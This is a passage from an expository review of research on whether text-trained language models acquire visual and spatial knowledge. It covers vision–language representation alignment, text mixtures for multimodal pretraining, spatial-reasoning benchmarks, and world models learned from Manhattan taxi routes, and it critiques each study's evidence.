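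A vision model and a language model can share enough structure for their representations to be matched without any paired examples. Balestriero and LeCun tested this using a method by Schnaus and colleagues. The method takes thousands of photographs and thousands of captions of other photographs, each represented as a point. It looks for groups of points that are arranged similarly in both collections, then rotates one collection onto the other. With the vision model DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, the match assigned new pictures to the right one of ten categories, such as airplane or cat, 83 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

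Agreement on broad categories can therefore be enough to work out which words go with which pictures. The method depends on the photographs and captions covering similar subjects, which they did here because both came from the same dataset. It was also less accurate with finer categories. With 100 kinds of object and five guesses per picture, accuracy was 48 percent for Qwen3-8B and 64 percent for the small network trained on matching texts.

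### Prompts to see and hear

A prompt can change how closely a text-only model's representations match a vision model's. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption and asked them to imagine seeing what it described, imagine hearing it, or just continue the text. They averaged each model's activations over the 128 tokens it wrote in response, and compared these averages with the vision model DINOv2's representations of the captioned pictures. For captions of sound recordings, they compared the averages with the representations of a model trained only on audio.

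Instructing the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, to see raised its agreement with the vision model and lowered its agreement with the audio model, while instructing it to hear did the opposite. When the instruction matched the sense being compared, larger models generally showed more agreement, and longer answers raised agreement further, up to a point.

The effect depended on what the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues used only the activations from reading the prompt, before the model had written anything, either instruction reduced agreement. Removing sensory words from the generated text also reduced agreement. Adding random visual words to captions didn't help, so the details had to suit the scene.

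One Wikipedia caption reads only "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction to imagine seeing the dish, the language model wrote about where it is eaten, and the caption's nearest neighbors included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural center in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described fried rice, an omelet and toppings, and the neighbors became other foods, such as spaghetti with pulled pork. The picture's neighbors in the vision model also mostly reflected how the food looked, so the overlap between the two sets of neighbors increased.

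The title's claim that words make language models "perceive" is too strong. The model received no picture and most likely wrote itself a better caption. This fits Huh and colleagues' finding that longer, more detailed captions increase agreement with vision models. But the original caption didn't include the information about rice and omelets, so the model must have learned it from its training text. As with the spontaneous associations that Chlapanis and colleagues tested, models have sensory information that they don't use unless the task calls for it.

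The instruction also helped a little with a practical task. Wang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only their captions. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

### What agreement can prove

People looking at the pictures wrote most of the captions in these tests, and programs trained on pictures wrote most of the rest. Each caption therefore already lists what matters in its picture. If two captions mention a surfer, a language model can represent them as similar because both are about surfing, while a vision model represents the two photographs as similar because both show a person on a wave. This agreement doesn't require the language model to have learned what a surfer looks like. A program that only counted the words two captions share would probably also agree with a vision model to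 some extent, so it would make a useful baseline, as static embeddings do for cities.

The captions can't explain all of the agreement, though, because Herbst and colleagues gave every language model the same captions, and the more capable ones agreed better with vision models. That difference must come from what the models had learned. A caption that is only a name is an even better test, because it contains no description. If a model places "Nasi goreng Pattaya" near other foods that look like it, that similarity comes from its training text.

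That text also came mostly from people who could see. Agreement between models can therefore show that human writing preserves some of the ways scenes resemble one another, and that a model can recover some of these by learning to predict the next word. It can't show that a machine would find the same structure without drawing on human perception.

Agreement also doesn't show that both models have converged on reality itself, as the hypothesis holds, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect broad agreement anyway from overlapping internet data. Two models could share a category such as "wedding" because people photograph and describe weddings in similar ways. Comparing language models with vision models trained on footage nobody selected, such as recordings from cameras fixed to vehicles or animals, would help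 show how much of the agreement reflects the world rather than human interests.

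## How little perceptual data a text-trained model needs

If a model has learned from text how directions or colors relate to one another, a few examples should be enough to connect the whole set to something outside language. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, compare this to being lost in the woods, where once someone points north, you also know which way south is. Testing a model this way is more demanding than probing it, because the model has to produce the answer itself, ideally about things the examples left out, while a probe's answer comes from a rule that the researcher fitted.

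### Directions and colors in a prompt

Patel and Pavlick tested four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion. These models accept only text, so the researchers represented directions and colors as text. They wrote each direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, where a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast", and each color as its red, green and blue values. The prompt listed examples with their names, then gave a new grid or color for the model to name. The researchers did not update the models' parameters.

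In the easier test, the prompt contained 20 grids that covered all the directions, and the model had to name the direction in a new grid. GPT-3 got 43 percent of compass directions right, compared with 13 percent for guessing. The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing.

The harder test left some words out of the examples. The prompt might include examples of north, east and northeast, and the model then had to label a grid where the answer was south. For colors, the examples were the six primary and secondary colors and 57 shades close to one of them, and the model had to name colors from elsewhere in the range.

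GPT-3's training data probably included lists of color codes, so it could have answered from memory. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. Every color name moved to a different code, but the distances between colors stayed the same, as if someone had pointed east and called it north. They also made random worlds by shuffling the names, which destroyed the relations. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for words missing from the examples.

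| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colors | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memorized codes can't explain its answers. For compass directions, the result is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 used relations it had learned from text. It couldn't copy "south" from the examples, and if it had just listed the directions missing from them, it should have done about as well in the random world. But it still got 70 percent of the answers wrong on a problem that is trivial for anyone who knows the compass directions.

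The color result is weaker because of how Patel and Pavlick scored it. An answer counted as correct if it matched any part of the right name, so "red" was correct for "deep tuscan red". A model could therefore get credit for navy blue by copying "blue" from the nearest example. Rotation keeps similar colors together, so copying would work equally well in the rotated worlds and fail in the random one, which is the pattern they found. Copying would also explain why GPT-3's answers were on average only 96 units from the right color, compared with 175 for a random color name. (The paper's discussion puts the color score at over 40 percent, but its table of results gives 23.)

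Size clearly mattered, but GPT-3 is more than 100 times as large as the largest GPT-2, and with no models in between we can't tell whether the ability grew gradually. Part of the difference is that the smallest model often failed to follow the format of the examples, which hid whatever it knew about colors. It answered with a word of the right kind, such as any color, only 53 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for GPT-3.

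### A linear map from pictures to a language model

GPT-3 connected words with numbers in a prompt, whereas Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used real pictures with GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They used a vision model as the image encoder and froze both networks, keeping all their parameters fixed. They trained only a linear map that converts each list of numbers from the encoder into a list of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J uses for words. GPT-J received these lists in place of words and wrote a caption.

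The map for BEIT, one of the encoders, has about 4 million weights (1,024 × 4,096), less than a thousandth of the number of parameters in GPT-J. Such a small addition could hardly make GPT-J describe pictures if it didn't already have suitable concepts.

The encoders' training data included different amounts of language. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, NF-ResNet from pictures with category labels such as "squirrel", and BEIT from pictures alone. The table shows how often GPT-J named the right animal in photographs of 50 species, how well its captions matched people's (a higher score is better), and how many questions about pictures it answered correctly after four examples.

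| Image encoder | Animals named | Caption score | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 54.9 | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet | 43% | 36.2 | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 13% | 22.3 | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | 0.4% | 4.8 | 37.4% |
| No picture | – | – | 37.0% |

In the last column, GPT-J answered 37 percent of the questions correctly without a picture. Adding pictures encoded by BEIT lowered its accuracy, and even CLIP raised it by only 3 points on average. The effect of CLIP varied widely with the kind of question. Accuracy rose from 10 percent to 64 percent on questions beginning "what animal is", but fell slightly on those beginning "is the", which mostly need a yes or no.

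When GPT-J produced the wrong word from BEIT's image encodings, the word was often related to the right one, such as another vehicle instead of a bus. Merullo and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad perceptual concepts, but that an encoder needs some training with language to separate the categories that words name. The second conclusion is supported by an additional experiment, in which BEIT's caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 after further training on category labels.

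The evidence from animals is less convincing than it looks, because any two animals are fairly close in the family tree of concepts used to score answers. When GPT-J named the wrong animal with BEIT, its answer scored 0.8 out of 1 for closeness to the right one, but random answers scored between 0.71 and 0.80, according to the paper's appendix. The errors for vehicles and other objects are more informative, because random answers there scored only about 0.4.

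BEIT's poor results may also be weak evidence about GPT-J. Probes trained directly on BEIT's output also had more trouble telling similar categories apart than probes trained on the other two encoders' output, so much of the detail was probably missing or hard to extract before it reached the language model.

Similarity scores between separately trained models can miss what this experiment shows. On pictures of ten kinds of animals, representational similarity analysis found very little agreement between GPT-J and any of the encoders, and the scores did not match how well each encoder worked with GPT-J. The linear map, like a probe, can pick out the relevant information from an encoder's output, which GPT-J must then be able to use.

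However, the map was trained on about ten passes through three million captioned pictures, far more than a few anchor points. With that many examples, it could have learned separately which visual features go with "squirrel" and which with "rabbit", without relying on any structure that the two networks share. The untrained encoder doesn't rule this out, because its output contains little that a linear map could use to recognize a squirrel. A stricter test would remove every caption that mentions squirrels from the training data and check whether GPT-J could still name a squirrel in a picture.

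### Which text prepares a model for pictures

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied the training text instead of the image encoder. In more than 100 training runs, they trained text-only models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, then adapted them to pictures. For the adaptation, they first trained a small network connecting an image encoder to the language model on 1 million captioned pictures, then trained on 3.5 million questions and instructions, 2 million of which came with pictures. Within each comparison of texts, the models had the same encoder and the same pictures, so any difference in their final scores should come from the text they were trained on.

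The scores are averages over 16 public tests in four groups: general questions about pictures, knowledge questions such as those about science diagrams, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions on topics such as counting, depth and position. Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of training text, although scores for reading text and charts depended much more on size.

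To compare kinds of text, Han and colleagues trained 16 three-billion-parameter models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The models that did best on vision-centric questions, all scoring above 42 percent, were trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about subjects such as art and food. The result for code is surprising because a classifier found descriptions of visible things in only 4 percent of the code passages. Models trained on web pages did best on general questions and on reading text and charts.

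When the researchers then varied the proportions, scores kept improving as text involving reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, increased to about 75 percent of the mixture. Small amounts of text describing how things look also helped, but adding more soon made little difference. The best of 30 mixtures contained about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description. The exact proportions of the best mixture mean little, though, because all 30 scored between 30.7 and 32.7 and the researchers used a single random seed.

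### Reasoning and perception priors

Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model at least two separate priors, meaning abilities it has before it is shown any pictures. The reasoning prior helps with multi-step problems and comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic text. The perception prior helps with recognizing what is in a picture and comes from text on many subjects. In a further test with 1,861 pictures, the model trained on web pages was best at identifying the object present, particularly when the object was not very large.

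The correlations between test scores weakly support this division. Across 105 models, scores on general questions correlated at 0.37 with scores on reading text and charts, and knowledge scores correlated at 0.33 with vision-centric scores. Scores from different pairs had correlations near zero or slightly negative. Two priors would produce this pattern, but we would expect higher correlations within each pair if each prior were a single ability.

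Han and colleagues got better evidence by repeating the experiment with DINOv2 and another encoder that had also learned from pictures without captions. With all three encoders, more reasoning text raised scores on knowledge and vision-centric questions. On the other tests, the trend varied by encoder. So the benefit of reasoning text doesn't depend on using an encoder trained with captions.

They also tried removing either the perception questions or the reasoning questions from the data used to adapt the models to pictures. Removing the perception questions greatly reduced scores on general questions and on reading text and charts, while removing the reasoning questions had smaller effects. They take this to mean that perception depends more on training with pictures and that reasoning comes mostly from text. But there were 1.8 million perception questions and 0.6 million reasoning questions,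 so removing the perception questions took away three times as much training data.

In the largest test, the researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language. The other used a "balanced" mixture with more code (35 percent instead of 20), more mathematics (10 instead of 5) and much less literature (2 instead of 20).

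| Tests | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 46.92 | 49.59 | +2.67 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | +2.14 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | +0.67 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | +0.28 |
| Overall | 37.32 | 38.64 | +1.32 |

The balanced model did better on every group of tests, so the choice of text still matters at this scale. But the gains don't fit the theory well. Extra code and mathematics should have helped most with knowledge and vision-centric questions, where the gains were smallest. The balanced model was also slightly better at language, so it may simply be a better model overall.

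Some of what looks like visual reasoning may also be skill at answering without seeing the picture. Before the normal training, Han and colleagues tried adding a "blind" stage in which the models practiced on questions about pictures they weren't given. This raised the balanced model's overall score by 0.92, almost as much as the better text did. Its knowledge score rose by 2.23, but its score for reading text and charts, where guessing is harder, fell by 1.03.

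The models' explanations were poor even after the most helpful training. As the share of code-related reasoning text rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of explanations that another language model judged logically sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 percent. The explanations also became six times as long, so part of what the models learned from code may be a writing style.

### How much the image encoder contributes

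One objection to the experiments with pictures is that the encoder does most of the perceptual processing. CLIP has already learned to group pictures by how people describe them, so the language model may only have to translate CLIP's output into words. The perceptual data also look small only if we leave out the data used to train the encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) that SigLIP 2, a common encoder, learned from 40 billion examples of images with text.

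The objection affects the broader claim that text-trained models need little perceptual data, but it doesn't undermine the comparisons between texts, because an encoder shared by every model can't explain why one model does better than another.

Brown and colleagues tested what the encoder contributes by training models with and without one, using the same data and total computation. An encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as one trained beforehand. Removing the encoder and feeding image patches directly into the language model lowered the average score on questions about pictures from 44.4 to 39.0. Making the language model larger by the same number of parameters didn't help, but adding vision-only parameters to its first eight layers raised the score to 45.0, slightly above the model with an encoder.

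Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern when they started from a language model already trained on 1 trillion tokens of text. The new encoder did better than the pretrained one. So a text-trained model doesn't need a pretrained vision network, but it does benefit from parameters reserved for vision, which have to learn from pictures. In this experiment, those parameters were trained on up to about 100 billion tokens of pictures and captions, far more than a few anchor points. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that vision needs much more data than language as models grow.

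### Text first, or text and pictures together

Training on text helps a model learn from pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept visual training at 50 billion tokens and added as much as 200 billion tokens of text. It reports that scores rose in all four groups of visual tests as the text increased. The relative gains were largest for knowledge questions and for reading text and charts, both of which also depend on language.

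Models that learn from text first and pictures later do worse than models that learn from both together. Brown and colleagues found this even when they kept the number of pictures the same. The order of training should hardly matter if text supplied all the structure and pictures only attached it to the world. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* calls the problem "vision laziness". After a longer text-only phase, the parts of the network reserved for pictures were less active, and the words in an answer drew less on the picture. A model that is already good at predicting text can often guess an answer from the wording of the question, so it gains less from using the picture.

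*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) used the opposite order with a small model, supplying visual information before text. It set the starting embeddings of some words from a vision model's features, as if someone had pointed at things and named them, then trained the model on text alone. Some of the visual information remained in the embeddings at the end of training, and text prediction improved for those words.

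Pictures may also fill gaps that text leaves in a model's verbal knowledge. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compared models trained on 250 billion tokens of text with models that also received 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text. The average score over 16 language tests hardly differed, but the models trained with pictures did substantially better on some purely verbal questions, and their advantage grew with model size. The paper attributes this to spatial and relational structure learned from pictures, but the accompanying text could also explain it, since the other models never read that text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) isolated the effect of the visual content and found that it barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. That result is an average, so it could hide an improvement on a small number of spatial questions.

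## Reasoning about space from verbal descriptions

A model can use stored knowledge to answer that Lisbon lies west of Madrid, but to locate the fridge in a kitchen that someone has just made up, it has to work from the description it is given. The table shows four kinds of question that researchers use to test this ability. The first three refer to the same scene: "You are standing in a kitchen, facing north. The fridge is north of you and the sink is east of you. A mug is on the table."

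| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stated position | Where is the mug? | On the table |
| Changing viewpoint | You turn to face east. Where is the fridge now? | On your left |
| Updating a scene | Someone puts the mug in the sink, then an apple in the fridge. Where is the mug? | In the sink |
| Rotating and joining shapes | Imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom center. What does it look like? | An umbrella |

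You can answer a recall question by finding the right sentence, but the viewpoint question requires a small calculation. Measured clockwise from north, the fridge is at 0° and you now face 90°, so the fridge is at 0 − 90 = −90° relative to you, or 90° to your left.

### Questions about simulated houses

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on MentalMap, a benchmark built from descriptions of 100 simulated houses in eight languages. They scored more than 47,000 answers per model. The table shows English results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the text-only Qwen2.5 32B. Every row counts only fully correct answers except the last, which gives partial credit.

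| Type of question | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts about objects | 89% | 87% |
| Positions relative to one object | 83% | 88% |
| Combining facts about several objects | 52% | 49% |
| Viewpoint and direction | 26% | 15% |
| Updating the scene after events | 57% | 56% |
| Writing out which objects are in what | 71% | 96% |

The paper's tables give DeepSeek's viewpoint score as 26 percent, though its text gives 23. The 26 percent is the average of 10 percent when DeepSeek answered at once and 43 percent when the prompt told it to think step by step. DeepSeek did no better, at 22 percent, when it received the scene as structured data instead of sentences, so trouble understanding English can't explain the low score.

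Pan and colleagues describe a universal "cliff" between retrieving facts and transforming them. Viewpoint questions are clearly hard for all these models, but scores fall less suddenly than "cliff" suggests. More than half of DeepSeek's fall from 83 to 26 percent comes one step earlier, when it has to combine facts about several objects without changing viewpoint. The paper's tables also contain exceptions to the rule that viewpoint scores are less than half of the scores on stated facts. In Korean, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41 percent on stated facts and 29 percent on viewpoint. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were not tested on the recall questions, so the size of their drop is unknown.

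The higher scores in the last two rows are less surprising given what the tasks require. A model can often update a scene by remembering where an object was last moved. The final task is to list which objects are inside which, such as a mug in a cabinet, so a model can get a perfect score without working out any directions.

Some of the viewpoint scores are also suspiciously low. When DeepSeek answered at once in English, it got none of the rotation questions right, although guessing among four directions would be right a quarter of the time. It may have misunderstood the questions, or the scoring may have rejected answers in the wrong form. On a yes-or-no question about rotation, SmolLM2, a tiny model that did badly on nearly everything, was right every time in Arabic and Thai and almost never in the other languages. That would happen if the correct answer were always the same and the model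 always gave the same answer within a language. Pan and colleagues recalculated the viewpoint scores without the yes-or-no question, and the large drop remained in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language.

Pan and colleagues tested 13 models, but none of the strongest of 2026, and they left models built for long reasoning to future work. Their results therefore cover only small and mid-sized models and a few older commercial ones.

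### Why people scored zero

Pan and colleagues also gave the test to people, at least three native speakers of each of the eight languages. The participants read each description on a screen and typed their answers, and were not allowed to take notes or draw. They averaged 41 percent on questions about updating a scene and 0 percent on viewpoint questions, in every language. Pan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the text format, which overloads working memory, and is not specific to language models.

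The pilot only weakly supports this conclusion. The researchers deliberately chose mostly hard items, and a description in the hardest group could mention more than 15 objects or require chaining three or more relations. The models were scored on the full set, so their scores aren't comparable with people's. People could also skip questions, which counted as wrong. Some viewpoint questions were yes-or-no, and anyone who guessed on those should have got some right. A score of exactly zero in eight languages therefore suggests that people skipped most of the questions or that the expected answers differed from those a reasonable person would give. The pilot also left out questions about stated facts, so it can't show that people's scores drop from one level to the next as the models' scores do.

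If a description is short, people can transform what they hear without taking notes. They scored well above zero on the imagery puzzles, which have only two to four steps.

### Puzzles made of imagined letters

The umbrella puzzle comes from a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Finke, Pinker and Farah. Many psychologists have thought that people can solve such puzzles only by forming a mental picture, because nothing in the words "D" and "J" suggests an umbrella. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models 12 of the original puzzles and 48 new ones. In one new puzzle, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third sits on top, and a v touches the bottom. The resulting shape could be an ice cream cone or a bunch of balloons.

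A hundred people each heard recordings of 15 puzzles and answered without drawing. Since several answers could be reasonable, 376 other people rated how well each answer fit a picture of the finished shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales also rated the answers, and the final score is the average of the two sets of ratings. The OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro ran with reasoning set to high, except where marked in the table. Claude Opus 4.1 could use up to 9,000 reasoning tokens, and the two Qwen models ran on their default settings.

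| Participant | Average score | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | yes |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | yes |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | yes |
| o3 | 3.13 | yes |
| People | 2.85 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | yes |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 | yes |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 | yes |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 | no |

McCarty and Morales conclude that the top four models did better than people on the puzzles. This holds for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro, but o3's lead doesn't meet their stricter threshold, which accounts for the number of comparisons. The models probably hadn't memorized the answers, because 48 puzzles were new and even the best models got some of the old ones wrong.

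The comparison with people isn't entirely even, because the participants had to hold every shape in memory, while a reasoning model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. This writing made a large difference, raising GPT-5's score from 2.04 with minimal reasoning effort to 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high.

A model that has read what letters look like could solve the umbrella puzzle with words alone. A capital D has a straight side on the left and a curve on the right. A quarter turn to the left puts the straight side at the bottom and the curve on top, making a dome. A J hanging from the middle of the dome is a stick with a hook at the end. The model could write down each of these facts and then search for an object with a dome and a hooked stick.

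People may not always need mental images to reason about space either. Participants who reported vivid mental images did no better than the others. The one participant who reported no mental images had the fifth-highest score, though a single case is weak evidence.

### Whether the skill comes from text

Every model that beat people was trained on images, so these results don't show that text alone is enough. The text-only models Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b all scored below people. R1 and gpt-oss-120b reason at length before answering, so written reasoning isn't enough by itself.

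But the text-only models were also weaker overall than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 VL are more closely matched, and Qwen 3 VL, which was trained on images, scored only 0.41 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. McCarty and Morales accept that training on images may have given the top models visual information in a form they handle like language.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) offers some evidence for this idea. Its puzzles about rotation and perspective were written entirely in text. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger relative of these models, solved 78 percent of the easy rotation puzzles, but only 23 percent after an intervention on a single direction in its activations that the paper connects with visual thinking. Equally strong changes in random directions lowered accuracy by only 7 points on average. The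 intervention may have kept the model from finishing some answers, so the paper puts more weight on the perspective-taking puzzles, where accuracy fell from 54 to 32 percent and random changes had little effect.

This shows that the model used the direction, but not that a text-only model would lack something similar. Testing that would require giving the same puzzles to a text-only model with the same architecture and training text, and few strong models have such a counterpart.

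### When pictures don't help

McCarty and Morales had o3 generate an image at every step and use the images to answer, and its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Two weaker models did about as well with images as without. These results suggest that the difficulty is not only a missing picture. However, image generators often make mistakes when they combine or modify parts, and one badly attached J would spoil every later step.

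In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) removed that source of error by giving a model accurate pictures. Each of their 40 problems showed a small stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the task was to find the alternative that can't be a rotated version of the original. Guessing gives a score of 33 percent, and people score about 79 percent. These problems use pictures throughout, so they test something different from reasoning about a verbal description.

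GPT-5.2 solved 50 percent of the problems without help. Hayashi and Hirata then connected it to a program that stored each object in three dimensions. The model could request turns such as "left:30" and receive a picture of the result. Over ten runs its accuracy ranged from 50 to 62.5 percent, so it solved at most five more problems than before.

Accuracy rose much more, to between 85 and 97.5 percent, with another version of the tool that let the model reset every object to a standard position, in which two identical stacks look exactly the same. The model could therefore compare two pictures taken from the same angle, but it couldn't work out which turns would produce such pictures. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 received pictures of an object before and after a 15-degree turn, and it identified the direction correctly for only one of six turns.

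Hayashi and Hirata blame the models' training more than their architecture. They also tested VGGT, a network of the same general type as a language model but trained to work out camera positions from pictures. It found the correct rotation between two views in 41 of 80 cases, compared with 14 for the language model with the rotation tool.

Tests from the second half of 2026 show similar weaknesses in newer models, again with pictures:

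| Test | Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four views of a scene | Find the view that contradicts the others | 39.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro) | 83.3% |
| MentalGrid | Predict a pictured scene after actions described in words | about 58% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | about 16 points higher |

The first test is from *Same Space or Not* (2026), where the other five models scored below 25 percent, no better than guessing among four views. The second is from *From Perception to Simulation* (2026), which also found that openly available models were much worse at predicting changes than at perceiving the original scene. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) found the widest gap between people and the best system on questions about perspective, where people scored 51 points higher.

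Models that score low on these tests might still succeed if the scene were described in words, because they may misread the picture before any spatial reasoning begins. Giving them the cubes' positions as coordinates would separate errors in reading the picture from errors in spatial reasoning. A quarter turn about the vertical axis moves a cube from (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z), so the whole task would become arithmetic.

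### Taxi rides and the map of Manhattan

A model can also learn about a space from routes through it, without a description of the whole space. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained small text-only networks only on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each ride was listed as a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as north or northeast. The networks never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections, or coordinates like those that probes recover from Llama-2.

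One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation for traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time. Given a new start and destination, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. Probes could also identify the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases.

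Predicting legal moves is a weak test, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time because columns are rarely full.

They therefore designed a stricter test. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. The same routes are open to both from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either ride. A perfect map scores 1 on this test. The networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on wandering scored 0.50.

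Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the rides produced by the network trained on random routes. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct rides gave a map much closer to the real one.

Detours exposed the problem. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if a street were closed. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 69 percent for the network trained on shortest routes. For the network trained on random walks, 74 percent of rides were still valid even when they replaced three-quarters of the turns.

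### A good map with an unreliable position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the wandering network's activations and found an accurate map after all. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least nine times out of ten that the taxi was there. They could also usually identify which intersection each street leads to.

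The network uses this map to choose its moves. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to a different corner next to its destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new corner. It never chose that turn without the change. Similarly specific edits made the Othello experiments persuasive, but researchers have not yet managed them with real cities in a large language model. The network also encodes the direction of the destination. Removing this information left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

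The mistakes happen because the network sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activations, so representing one also partly activates others. Usually the signal for the true position is the strongest. It weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these errors still lead to a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

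This also explains most of the low scores on the test with two rides to the same corner. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs, and the activations gave the correct corner for both rides in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, on long and unusual continuations. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the network's score on this test from 0.52 to 0.69 and its success rate with detours from 63 to 72 percent. A considerable share of the failures remains unexplained.

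Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the two networks trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, only 13 and 17 percent of their intersections were reliably identifiable. Networks probably learn less about the map from shortest routes because these rarely show what lies beyond a wrong turn. But the training data also included far more wandering rides, 91 million against 2.9 million shortest routes, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of route type from the effect of quantity.

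Results also depend on what a network is trained to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks on the wandering rides to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, and the reconstructed map looked more like Manhattan. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improved scores on the two-ride test.

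Vafa and colleagues gave ordinary language models a similar test, using clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" to describe how three people were arranged in three seats. When the clues allowed only one arrangement, the text-only Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters found it 98 percent of the time. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored only 0.25 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21. These low scores show that a model can't be relied on to apply whatever picture of the seats it has, though after the taxi result they no longer prove that the picture is incoherent.

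### Written steps as working memory

Both the taxi network and the language models can have the right facts and still fail when they have to keep track of a changing situation while using them. A language model that answers immediately has to find the relevant facts, transform them and choose a word in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out its steps, each intermediate result becomes part of the text it reads next, so it can look up "you are now facing east" instead of working it out again. Strengthening the taxi network's position signal after every move had a similar effect.

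If this explanation is right, written steps should help more with transformation than with recall. On MentalMap in English, written steps raised DeepSeek's score by 32 points on viewpoint questions, 14 on questions about stated facts and about 5 on questions about how objects are arranged. On viewpoint questions, Qwen3.5-Flash gained 24 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.

But other models got worse. Qwen2.5 7B lost 16 points on viewpoint and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15. A written step helps only if it is correct, and a model that confuses left and right will carry the mistake into its later steps. Long reasoning can also break an answer's format. When the prompt asked Mistral 7B to reason before writing out a whole scene as structured data, the share of its answers that a program could read fell from 70 to 7 percent. Pan and colleagues also note that in two earlier studies of mazes described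 in text, performance depended sharply on the presentation of the maze and the wording of the prompt.

The same reasoning explains why pictures helped so little. Notes help a model only if it can write them accurately and read them back. The models in these studies can do both with words and numbers, but o3's image generator made unreliable drawings, and GPT-5.2 couldn't tell which way an object had turned even in accurate drawings. Current models seem to reason about space better in words than in pictures, although people usually find a sketch easier.

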